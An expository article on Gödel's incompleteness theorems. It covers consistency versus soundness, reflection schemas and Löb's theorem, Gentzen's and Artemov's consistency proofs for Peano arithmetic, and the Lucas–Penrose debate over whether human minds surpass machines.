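People probably confuse consistency with soundness partly because many of the best-known examples in discussions of proof are Π1 sentences, including Goldbach's conjecture, Fermat's last theorem, G and Con(T). If a consistent system proves one of these sentences, we can correctly infer that it is true.

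Errors in a consistent system are also hard to detect. If the system contains Q, every calculation it proves is correct, and no number is a counterexample to any Π1 sentence it proves. U's error is to prove that a certain search succeeds. Running the search can't refute this, because however long it has gone without success, it might still succeed later.

### The ladder from consistent to sound

The standards between consistency and soundness involve slightly more complicated sentences. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a given mechanical check". The twin prime conjecture is an example. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, x and y pass a given mechanical check". Further alternations of "every" and "some" give Σ3, Π3 and so on. A system is Σn-sound if it proves no false Σn sentence, and Πn-sound if it proves no false Πn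 sentence.

A system that contains Q is consistent exactly when it is Π1-sound, as shown in the previous section. Assadi and Salehi show that such a system is Σ1-sound exactly when it is Π2-sound. Suppose, for example, that a Σ1-sound system proves the twin prime conjecture. Then for each number n, it also proves that there is a twin pair above n. Each of these statements is a Σ1 sentence and therefore true, so the conjecture is true. A proof in a system that is merely consistent would not establish that the conjecture is true.

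| Standard | Provable sentences that must be true | A system that meets no higher standard |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Π1 | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| Σ1-sound | Σ1, Π1 and Π2 | PA + "PA proves a false Σ1 sentence" |
| Sound | all sentences of arithmetic | none, since this is the highest standard; PA meets it |

The system in the middle example is unsound, because PA is sound and so the extra axiom is false. But the system is still Σ1-sound. Suppose it proved a false Σ1 sentence σ. Then PA + ¬σ would prove that PA is Σ1-sound. We could then argue within PA + ¬σ that if PA + ¬σ were inconsistent, PA would prove σ, so σ would be true, contradicting the axiom ¬σ. PA + ¬σ would therefore prove its own consistency. But ¬σ is true, so PA + ¬σ is sound and hence consistent, and the second theorem implies that it cannot prove its own consistency.

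Infinitely many levels of soundness lie between Σ1-soundness and full soundness, because for every n some Σn-sound systems are not Σn+1-sound. In *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, Chao and Seraji (2016) prove a counterpart of the second theorem for Σ1-soundness. They show that no Σ1-sound formal system of arithmetic proves its own Σ1-soundness, even if it is too weak to contain Q.

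Not everyone accepts that PA belongs at the top. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *Soundness does not come for free (if at all)*, describe the soundness of PA as "something like an article of faith" and ask whether anyone knows that PA is even consistent. The usual answer is that PA's axioms are plainly true of the natural numbers, but this will not persuade someone who doubts that induction holds for every formula. Lajevardi and Salehi also note that logicians have no agreed definition of soundness for set theory, where one supposedly sound theory might prove the continuum hypothesis and another refute it. The definition used here avoids that problem because it applies only to sentences of arithmetic.

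### Why one sentence cannot express soundness

Con(T) is a single sentence. To express soundness the same way, we would need a sentence like "for every x, if x codes a sentence that T proves, then the sentence with code x is true". Arithmetic can express every part of that sentence except "is true".

Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth holds because, if a formula defined truth, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. Provability does not lead to the same contradiction, because T does not prove □φ → φ for every φ.

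Arithmetic can, however, define truth for limited classes of sentences. Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, note that for each n above 0, a formula defines truth for Σn sentences. This is how the middle system in the table can have an axiom about false Σ1 sentences. Beklemishev (2023), in *Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra*, expresses "every Σn-sentence provable in T is true" as a single sentence for each n and treats Con(T) as the case n = 0. But no single formula defines truth for Σn sentences for every n.

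Tarski's theorem also explains why the obvious proof that PA is sound does not work within PA. The argument is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true by induction on the length of proofs. PA has an induction axiom for every formula in its language, but none of those formulas means "is true". The proof works in a system that adds a suitable notion of truth to PA, though that system cannot define truth for its own, larger language.

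### Three ways to add trust in T

A person who trusts T can express that trust by adding an axiom or a collection of axioms. Three choices are common, each stronger than the one before if T is sound.

**Con(T)** is the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1. T + Con(T) proves □φ → φ for every Π1 sentence φ, because T can reproduce the elementary argument that consistent systems prove only true Π1 sentences. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) states a version of the equivalence between Con(T) and this schema for weak systems of arithmetic.

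**The soundness schema.** This adds □φ → φ for every sentence φ. It implies Con(T), which follows from the case where φ is 0 = 1, but Con(T) does not imply the whole schema. To see why, let φ be ¬Con(T). The schema then includes

□¬Con(T) → ¬Con(T),

which means that if T proves its own inconsistency, T is inconsistent. Equivalently, if T is consistent, T does not refute Con(T), so T + Con(T) is consistent as well. If T + Con(T) proved this instance, it would therefore prove its own consistency. By the second theorem, it does not, provided that it is consistent, as it is when T is sound. U shows how the instance can fail, since U proves its own inconsistency but is consistent.

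*Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency* (Beklemishev, 1995) measures how much stronger the local reflection schema is than a statement of consistency. If we start with a sufficiently strong theory T, add Con(T), then add the consistency of the resulting system, and continue through all finite stages, the result proves the same Π1 sentences as T with the local reflection schema added once.

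**Uniform reflection** extends the schema from single sentences to formulas with a variable that stands for a number. For each formula φ(x), it adds the axiom "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" (Frittaion 2024, *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic*).

Goodstein's theorem shows why the difference between uniform reflection and the soundness schema matters. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0, and PA can also prove that all these proofs exist. Uniform reflection for PA then yields Goodstein's theorem. The soundness schema yields only separate conclusions about the sequences from 4, 5 and so on, which PA could prove anyway.

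Adding the schema repeatedly still leaves some true sentences unprovable. Frittaion cites Feferman's result that everything provable this way, even after infinitely many stages, already follows from PA together with the true Π1 sentences. Goodstein's theorem is true but does not follow from them. Repeatedly adding uniform reflection, however, makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable at some stage. This does not contradict the first incompleteness theorem, because the infinite stages need codes and no computer can recognise which codes are legitimate.

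Which of these additions are reasonable depends on why one trusts T. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) suggests that accepting reflection over T is natural once one has accepted T. This is plausible if accepting T means believing its axioms are true. Someone who believes only that T is consistent has reason to add Con(T) but not the others.

### A soundness axiom that covers itself

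Adding the soundness schema for PA to PA gives another sound system, because PA is sound and so every instance of the schema is true. The enlarged system proves Con(PA), but not its own consistency. One can then add the soundness schema for the enlarged system, and so on. Each system in the sequence proves every instance of the soundness schema for the earlier systems, but not every instance of its own.

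It is tempting to save effort by adding a schema that covers the new system from the start. Let W be PA together with □φ → φ for every φ, where □ now means provability in W, including the use of these very axioms. Such a system exists, because the diagonal lemma allows a list of axioms to refer to itself. But W is inconsistent:

1. For every φ, W proves □φ → φ, because this is one of its axioms.
2. W is a formal system that contains PA, so Löb's theorem applies to it. If W proves □φ → φ, then W proves φ.
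3. W therefore proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

This argument does not apply to PA extended with the soundness schema for PA. The □ in the new axioms refers to proofs in PA, while Löb's theorem for the extended system concerns proofs in the extended system.

Adding even an axiom that asserts the consistency of the system containing it makes that system inconsistent. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C that PA proves equivalent to the consistency of PA + C. PA + C therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent, and C is false. W also has a false axiom. Since W proves 0 = 1, the axiom □(0=1) → 0=1 has a true first half and a false second half.

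*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* summarises the theorem as showing that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". This is correct for systems like W, whose soundness axioms cover themselves. It does not follow that PA is unsound, or that no consistent system can prove every instance of the soundness schema for PA.

W's axioms are also much stronger than a rule that lets a system conclude φ once it has proved □φ. If T is Σ1-sound, this rule adds no theorems, because any □φ that T proves is true, so T already proves φ. A proof can use the implication □φ → φ even when T has not proved □φ. The proof of Löb's theorem does this at line 8, where □φ holds only on the assumption □γ.

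## Does the second theorem put a system's consistency beyond proof?

Mathematicians have proved PA consistent in several ways. The second theorem implies only that each of these proofs uses some principle that PA lacks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theorem leaves open whether a conclusive argument for a system's consistency exists, and such arguments do exist for many systems.

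Gerhard Gentzen's 1930s proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent does not need a system stronger than PA. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018), which expands an answer to the online question "Is PA consistent? do we know it?", reconstructs a worry that wrongly assumes otherwise. According to this worry, only a system stronger than PA can prove Con(PA), so any proof assumes more than it establishes and the question stays open forever.

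### Two proofs that PA is consistent

Set theory can construct the natural numbers and prove in the usual way that PA is sound and therefore consistent. The proof does not need the full strength of ZFC. Chow compares it to showing that the axioms for algebraically closed fields are consistent by pointing out that the complex numbers satisfy them, an argument nobody doubts.

Some people object to the proof that PA is consistent because it treats the natural numbers as a completed infinite set and assumes that every formula of arithmetic expresses a definite property of numbers. Some of these properties are uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every number whether it has the property. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky raised a doubt of this kind about the proof in a 2010 lecture.

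Gentzen's proof avoids infinite sets. In outline:

1. Assign to every proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀.
2. Describe a mechanical procedure that turns any proof of 0 = 1 into another proof of 0 = 1 with a smaller ordinal.
3. If PA had a proof of 0 = 1, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀.
4. There is no such sequence, so PA has no proof of 0 = 1.

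Each of these ordinals can be written as a finite list. Chow uses nested brackets: [] is 0, [[]] is 1, [[],[]] is 2 and [[[]]] is ω. A computer can easily tell which of two such lists represents the larger ordinal. Primitive recursive arithmetic, which is far weaker than PA, is strong enough for the first three steps. Only the fourth goes beyond PA, and Gentzen needs it only for sequences that a simple program generates.

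Primitive recursive arithmetic with this one extra principle proves Con(PA), which PA does not. But the extended theory lacks PA's induction axioms for complicated formulas, so neither theory proves everything the other does. Someone who distrusts those axioms but finds the principle about ordinals clear can learn something from Gentzen's proof.

### Does the theorem give a reason to doubt PA?

The theorem is not evidence against PA. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the one expressing its own consistency. PA's failure to prove Con(PA) is what we should expect if PA is consistent, and by the theorem, a proof of Con(PA) in PA would show that PA is inconsistent.

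Even if Gödel's second theorem had been false, a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of its own consistency would not have reassured anyone. People who doubt PA's axioms should also doubt what follows from them. Chow writes that doubts about a system "would hardly be allayed just because it vouched for itself".

In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed to justify powerful systems by using elementary, "finitary" reasoning about strings of symbols to prove them consistent. The second theorem damages this programme. If primitive recursive arithmetic proved Con(ZFC), then ZFC, which contains that arithmetic, would prove Con(ZFC) too and would be inconsistent. A weak system therefore cannot prove the usual consistency sentence for a consistent stronger system that contains it.

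Those who have seriously questioned PA had other reasons. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that even a fragment of primitive recursive arithmetic is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

### How much can PA prove about itself?

For each number n, PA proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", because checking one number is a calculation. Grobner (2026) points out in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that PA would prove all these sentences even if it were inconsistent, so these proofs are no evidence of its consistency.

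For each number n and sentence φ, PA also proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If n does not, PA can verify this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. Logicians call this principle explicit reflection because it refers to a specific proof. According to Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Gödel noticed it in 1938, but the work wasn't published until 1995.

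More surprisingly, PA proves the consistency of every finite fragment of itself, as Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952. Let F be a finite list of PA's axioms. PA can reason as follows:

1. Any proof of 0 = 1 from F can be rewritten so that its formulas are no more complicated than the axioms in F.
2. Arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to that level of complexity.
3. The axioms in F are true by this definition, and the rules preserve truth, so every line of the rewritten proof is true.
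4. But 0 = 1 is not true, so F does not prove it.

The argument needs a new truth definition and more induction as the axioms in F become more complicated. It also implies that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA. If one were, PA would prove that list consistent and hence prove its own consistency.

### Why the instances do not add up

Any proof of 0 = 1 in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so it would also be a proof in some finite fragment of PA. For each finite fragment, PA proves that the fragment is consistent. Why, then, does PA not prove Con(PA)?

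Let Fₙ consist of the first n axioms of PA.

1. For each n, PA proves Con(Fₙ). This is Mostowski's theorem.
2. The proof of Mostowski's theorem is itself elementary, so PA proves "for every n, PA proves Con(Fₙ)".
3. PA also proves "if Con(Fₙ) holds for every n, then Con(PA)", because every proof uses finitely many axioms.
4. To combine these results, PA would have to pass from "for every n, PA proves Con(Fₙ)" to "for every n, Con(Fₙ)".

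The fourth step is a case of uniform reflection, which PA does not prove. People who accept PA's axioms take the step without noticing, because they believe that whatever PA proves is true.

The simpler sentences "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and so on do not imply Con(PA) either. They are all theorems of PA, so anything they imply is also a theorem of PA, but Con(PA) is not. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves all of them and is consistent, since none of them is about the non-standard numbers that satisfy "x codes a proof of 0 = 1" in its models.

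Explicit reflection is weaker than the soundness schema in the same way. To use "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", one needs to know n, whereas the schema □φ → φ assumes only that some number codes a proof. When φ is 0 = 1, explicit reflection for a given n amounts to the calculation that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, while □φ → φ amounts to Con(PA).

### What the theorem depends on

The second theorem concerns one sentence, Con(T), and the theorem's proof relies on the three derivability conditions. A different provability formula can define exactly the same set of provable sentences and still violate those conditions.

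Grobner gives a deliberately silly example in which φ is "provable*" if φ is provable and is not the sentence 0 = 1. PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*, but D2 fails for provability*. PA proves S0 = 0 → 0 = 1, so with D2 it could also prove that S0 = 0 is not provable, which is equivalent to Con(PA).

A Rosser proof of φ is a proof of φ such that no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, every proof in PA is a Rosser proof. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code m, and can prove that no number below m codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a larger code and not count as a Rosser proof, so PA proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Heck, 2019) observes that the same argument works for many inconsistent systems, as long as their first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before their first proof of 0 = 1.

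Feferman showed in 1960 that one can get a similar result by keeping the ordinary notion of proof and describing the axioms oddly. Let A(x) mean "x is an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA up to and including x are consistent". Since PA is consistent, A holds of exactly PA's axioms. By Mostowski's theorem, PA can even prove this for each particular axiom. And PA proves that the axioms satisfying A are consistent together:

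- If every initial list of PA's axioms is consistent, there is no contradiction to find.
- If some initial list is inconsistent, then A admits only the axioms that come before the trouble starts, and these are consistent.

In this trick, A is not a mechanical test for axioms, because it includes the claim that no contradiction will ever turn up. PA also does not prove that all its axioms satisfy A, since that would amount to proving Con(PA). Feferman's own version of the second theorem excludes such cases by requiring the formula that defines the axioms to be Σ1.

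Dan Willard's self-verifying systems, which Chow cites, keep a natural consistency statement but weaken the arithmetic. They treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers and do not prove that every two numbers have a product. They therefore cannot prove that the enormous codes used in the proof of the second theorem exist. This allows them to include an axiom asserting their own consistency, whereas an extension of PA with such an axiom about itself would be inconsistent. In the versions where every two numbers have a sum, the axiom covers only proofs of a restricted form. We know from ordinary mathematics that Willard's systems are consistent, and their own axiom adds nothing to our confidence.

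### Artemov's selector proofs

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA does prove its own consistency, in the sense that Hilbert intended. *Provability of Consistency*, his survey from November 2026, presents consistency as an infinite family of sentences, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for n = 0, 1, 2, .... A proof of such a family consists of a selector and a verifier. The selector is a program that takes n and outputs a PA proof of the sentence for n. The verifier is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

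Given a number d that codes a proof in PA, Artemov's selector works like this:

1. It computes how complicated the formulas in d are and chooses a truth definition that covers them.
2. It writes a PA proof that every line of d is true by that definition.
3. It adds a PA proof that 0 = 1 is not true by that definition, and concludes that d is not a proof of 0 = 1.

The verifier then proves "for every x, the selector's output on x codes a PA proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

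Artemov has two main reasons for calling this a proof of consistency. Hilbert asked for an operation on derivations and a proof that it always succeeds, which is what a selector proof provides. Mathematicians also routinely prove infinite families of statements this way. PA's principle of complete induction, for example, is a separate sentence for each formula, and textbooks prove it by giving a recipe that works for all of them.

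In the survey, Artemov calls the second theorem "a flawless logical truth" and accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA). Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, because PA already proves any sentence whose proof the selector outputs. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and Artemov agrees that the consistency of set theory still cannot be proved in PA.

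Gadsby (2025) develops the general theory in *Properties of Selector Proofs* and proves a lemma that shows what the second theorem rules out. If all the selector's outputs used axioms from one finite fragment of PA, PA could prove Con(PA), because PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite fragments. Artemov's selector avoids this because it needs more and more axioms as d becomes more complicated.

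### Is the family of instances the consistency statement?

Artemov's 2019 preprint provoked a long exchange on the mailing list where Solovay and Franzén had posted. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, replied that logicians had long known how to prove weaker schemas of this kind and that he saw no new philosophical insight. He later argued that if proving each instance separately were enough, any proof of Goldbach's conjecture, however advanced its methods, would make the conjecture finitarily provable, since each instance is a simple calculation. Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, denied that this follows, distinguishing his construction from an argument that merely assumes PA is sound. The difference lies in the verifier, because the truth of a conjecture does not guarantee that PA proves "for every n, PA proves the nth instance". Heck accepts this point.

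However, Heck shows that the verified statement is very weak when the instances concern consistency. Let T be any system that contains Q. A weak fragment of PA proves "for every n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1", by considering two cases:

- If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including this.
- If T is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and T can verify this by calculation.

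The argument applies even to PA + 0 = 1. Gadsby's theory leads to the same conclusion. T has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, this condition is trivial, since T only has to prove "if T is consistent, then T is consistent".

Artemov replied that this was not his proposal. In a second post, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) answered that Artemov's proof is still just an informal proof of the same weak statement. The 2026 survey discusses a "gerrymandered" selector that uses Heck's two cases. Artemov rejects it because it can output a correct proof even when d is a proof of 0 = 1. He requires the selector to come from a genuine informal argument for consistency, and notes that defenders of Con(PA) also rely on informal judgement when they reject Rosser's formula.

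That comparison is fair, but the difficulty remains. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) uses truth definitions to extend the construction to every formal system in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. This includes PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency, and even PA + 0 = 1. Artemov answers that the informal half of the proof fails if the system is inconsistent. But then the assurance comes from the informal argument, which assumes that the axioms are true, rather than from anything the system proves. Artemov himself writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the system.

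The two sides also disagree about what Con(PA) means. Artemov considers it stronger than consistency, because in non-standard models "for every x" also covers objects that do not code real proofs. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, objects that a sentence of arithmetic gets its meaning from the standard model, where Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Non-standard models help explain why PA does not prove Con(PA), but they do not affect what it means. If they did, every true Π1 sentence that PA fails to prove would misstate the fact it is meant to express. Artemov (2019), in *Forward*, responds that the standard model is the default when we ask whether a sentence is true, but not when we ask whether PA proves it.

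A later result of Artemov's seems to support Heck. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov 2025) shows that PA proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to the claim that every sentence in the family is true. Artemov uses this to argue that the family faithfully represents consistency. But it also means that stating in PA that the whole family holds amounts to stating Con(PA), which PA does not prove.

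Part of the dispute is over what "prove" means. Gadsby notes that PA has a selector proof of Goodstein's theorem, and Artemov lists this among the method's successes. Someone who concludes from a selector proof that PA proves its own consistency should therefore also say that PA proves Goodstein's theorem, a standard example of a truth that PA does not prove. Grobner treats selector proofs as a real intermediate level between checking instances one at a time and proving Con(PA). He extends them to set theory without claiming to challenge Gödel.

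Artemov also infers that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, and that it undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument that human minds surpass machines. He is right that the second theorem never prevented a program from checking its own proofs one by one. But a program that has a finished proof can already check whether its last line is 0 = 1. To rely on proofs it does not yet have, it would need general principles such as □φ → φ. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so Löb's theorem limits these principles as before.

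## Do the theorems show that human minds can do what machines cannot?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that a person can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that a given machine cannot prove, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a second one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. Logicians commonly agree that neither argument succeeds, though they have found it harder to say what is wrong with Penrose's second one.

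### Lucas's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Every machine that produces statements of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system T, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
3. A human mind can see that G is true.
4. The mind can therefore do something that this machine cannot.
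5. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so the mind is not a machine.

Reprogramming the machine to accept G does not help, because the new machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel sentence. Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that people can only triumph over one machine at a time, and that another machine could always answer the question that defeated the first. Lucas replied that the issue is whether any single machine matches the mind, and that one difference is enough to show that a machine does not. This reply works if step 3 is correct for every machine.

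But step 3 is the weak one, because seeing that G is true requires knowing that T is consistent. We can easily know this for PA, but the argument requires us to know it for every consistent machine, including machines whose systems nobody can assess. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example like Franzén's, but uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as the axiom added to PA, instead of Goldbach's conjecture. This system too is consistent exactly when its extra axiom is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true.

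Lucas could say that an idealised mind could settle whether a system is consistent. But a mind that could do this for every system could also determine whether each Π1 sentence is true, which no machine can do. As Koellner points out, to assume that minds have this ability is already to assume that they can do what machines cannot.

Lucas also confuses consistency with soundness when he writes that a consistent system proves "only truths". The mistake is harmless here because G is a Π1 sentence, and consistency is enough to ensure that any Π1 sentence the system proves is true.

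### Can a mind know that it is consistent?

Hilary Putnam made the main objection in 1960, against a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. For an arbitrary system T, a person can prove only "if T is consistent, then G". T proves this too, so the person has no advantage over the machine.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers the case where some sound formal system F captures all our reasoning. By the second theorem, we could not then prove that F is consistent, which is not surprising if F is as complicated as a human brain.

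Lucas acknowledged that his argument works only if we can say that the machine is consistent. He answered that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency within the system, and that a mind can still argue for it informally from outside. He thought it reasonable for people to assert their own consistency, because they withdraw contradictions when they notice them and because thought would otherwise be impossible.

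These are reasons for confidence in our own consistency, but they do not show that a particular system T is consistent. To infer that T is consistent, Lucas has to use his opponent's claim that T is a correct model of his mind. If that claim is true and he is consistent, then T is consistent. But his conclusion that G is true then depends on the assumption that he is T, and a machine that made the same assumption could draw the same conclusion.

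In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose instead argued that if a formal system F captured our reasoning, we could see by inspecting F that it is sound, because its axioms would be evident to us and we would not rely on dubious rules. Chalmers objected that a program that simulates a brain need not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can construct a formal system with the same output, but its "rules" might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. He gave neural networks as an example of programs that do not break down into axioms and rules.

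In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) said we could still know the procedures people use to build an intelligent robot, even if the finished program were too complicated to understand. This is a fair description of how developers train neural networks. But Penrose's argument requires us to know that everything the network will assert is true, and we can't know that just from knowing how it learned.

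### Do human mistakes matter?

Turing pointed out in a 1947 lecture that the theorems do not restrict a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. Such a machine might assert its own Gödel sentence, and people make mistakes too. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas replied that human contradictions are more like malfunctions than the normal operation of an inconsistent system, because people who were inconsistent systems would be willing to say anything at all. He called human beings "not so much inconsistent as fallible" and claimed that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to Gödel's theorem.

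He is right that people do not believe everything, but his claim about self-correcting machines is false in general. A program can go through all Π1 sentences, accept each one when it reaches it, and keep searching for counterexamples, withdrawing any sentence it finds a counterexample to. It eventually withdraws every false Π1 sentence and never withdraws a true one, so the sentences it keeps permanently include the Gödel sentence of every consistent system.

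This does not contradict the first theorem, because no formal system proves exactly the Π1 sentences that the program keeps. The link in step 1 between a machine and a formal system therefore fails for this program. The program is a poor model of a mathematician, since it accepts Goldbach's conjecture for no reason and can never rule out having to withdraw a sentence later, though fallible mathematicians cannot rule that out either.

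Penrose answered the objection that mathematicians make mistakes by distinguishing what they actually do from what they could in principle come to see. He argued that individual errors are correctable, and that mathematicians can recognise them because they have access to an ideal standard of proof, which he considered beyond computation. He also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it.

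The distinction weakens his conclusion about actual brains. Penrose conceded that it may "seem not unreasonable" that mathematicians are computational even though their ideal is not. He then asked how computational beings could approximate such an ideal. The program above is a simple example. No computer can list all and only the true Π1 sentences, but the program's answer for each one is eventually correct.

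Chalmers preferred to grant that we are sound and to deny that we can know which formal system we are. He did not want to rely on human error because, if our mistakes were the only problem with the argument, we would have some arithmetical abilities that no sound formal system could reproduce, which he found implausible.

### Could we be a machine without knowing which one?

Suppose the mind is a machine with a sound formal system F. The mind cannot prove F's Gödel sentence, but it might not notice this because it does not know that F is its own system. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this possibility in an influential 1967 criticism of Lucas.

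Brain science might one day identify F, but Chalmers argues that a person who identified F from a brain scan would be using information from outside F. F's consistency can become provable without contradiction once F is given extra information. A contradiction would arise only if we could identify F, and know that it is sound, by pure reasoning, and there is no reason to think that we could.

Lucas treated the dispute as a game in which the mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, has to move first by specifying a machine. Lucas then finds the sentence that defeats it. But the mechanist claims only that some machine matches the mind, and one can have reason to believe this without being able to specify the machine. Even if the mechanist does specify one, Lucas still has to show that it is consistent.

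Penrose accepted that our minds could logically be following an algorithm that we could not recognise as our own, but he considered this far-fetched. The algorithm would have to produce every Π1 sentence that humans could come to see as true, including some that standard set theory does not prove. Penrose doubted that natural selection could have produced it, since our ancestors did not need advanced mathematics to survive. He thought selection more likely favoured a general ability to understand, which he took to be non-computational. This is an argument about biology and plausibility, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

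### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In 1951 he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, and that both could be true.

The argument concerns an idealised mind with unlimited time and memory. Let K be the set of all sentences of arithmetic such a mind could prove, and assume they are all true.

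1. Suppose that some machine matches the mind, so that K consists of the theorems of a formal system F.
2. Everything in K is true, so F is sound.
3. By the first theorem, some true sentence is not provable in F.
4. That sentence is not in K, so the mind cannot prove it. The mind cannot refute it either, because it proves only truths.

If a machine matches the idealised mind, there are truths that the mind can never prove. Lucas claimed that no machine matches the mind. To derive this from Gödel's disjunction, he would also have to show that an idealised mind could settle every problem of arithmetic, which nobody has shown.

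Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he could prove it. He did claim to have shown that nobody can consistently say of a particular system "I perceive that these axioms are correct, and they contain all of my mathematics". A person who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and the axioms do not prove this. A rule that generates all our mathematics might still exist, but we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it generates is correct.

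Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Feferman objected in the London Review of Books that the proof lacks mathematical precision because the concept of mind is vague. Koellner deals with this by stating the assumptions as axioms. His framework builds on work by the logician William Reinhardt. In it, the idealised mind knows every logical truth, draws every consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. These assumptions are extreme, since most logical truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants them because they favour Lucas and Penrose.

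Gödel's disjunction is provable in this framework, but the claim that the mind surpasses every machine is not. Koellner reports results about three versions of the opposing view:

| Claim about the idealised mind | Status in the framework |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind. | Consistent with the axioms (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine matches it. | Consistent with the axioms (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
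| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to match it. | Refutable (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without knowing which one. Similarly, an idealised mind could know that it is a machine without knowing which machine it is. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have seen a valid argument against the third claim and taken it to refute the first.

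### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's second argument tries to avoid the question of whether we could recognise our own system as sound. It begins with the supposition "I am F", which means that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans. Penrose reasons roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F. I trust my methods of proof, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". On the supposition, this assumption is true, so F′ is sound too.
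3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. I have just derived this Gödel sentence from "I am F" by my own methods, so F′ should be able to derive it as well.
5. But a sound system does not prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F.
6. F could have been any formal system, so no formal system captures my methods.

The argument does not require me to examine F or to know that I am F. Chalmers found it much more interesting than the earlier arguments and wrote that he saw no immediate knockdown refutation. He concluded that its mistake is to assume that I can know with certainty that I am sound.

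Chalmers writes B(φ) for "I believe φ" and assumes that B satisfies the same three derivability conditions as the provability predicate □. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem then also works for belief, with a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence" in place of the Gödel sentence G. So if I am certain that I am consistent, my beliefs are inconsistent.

The proof does not assume that I am a machine, so being certain that I am consistent leads to a contradiction even if my mind is not computational. Penrose therefore cannot attribute the contradiction in his argument to the assumption that I am F.

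Löb's theorem leads to the same diagnosis. Steps 1 and 2 imply that if I am F, my methods do not refute "I am F". Equivalently, if my methods prove "I am not F", then I am not F. This has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "I am not F", so by Löb's theorem I can prove φ. But if I trust my methods in general, I should also accept "if my methods prove that I am F, then I am F". The same theorem would then let me prove that I am F. The reasoning supports both conclusions, so it cannot establish either.

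Penrose replied that a system can believe in its own soundness without contradiction if we restrict the sentences it may assert. He imagined an oracle, a non-computational device that asserts exactly the true Π1 sentences. "I do not assert this sentence" is not a Π1 sentence, so the contradiction does not arise because the oracle never has to decide whether to assert it.

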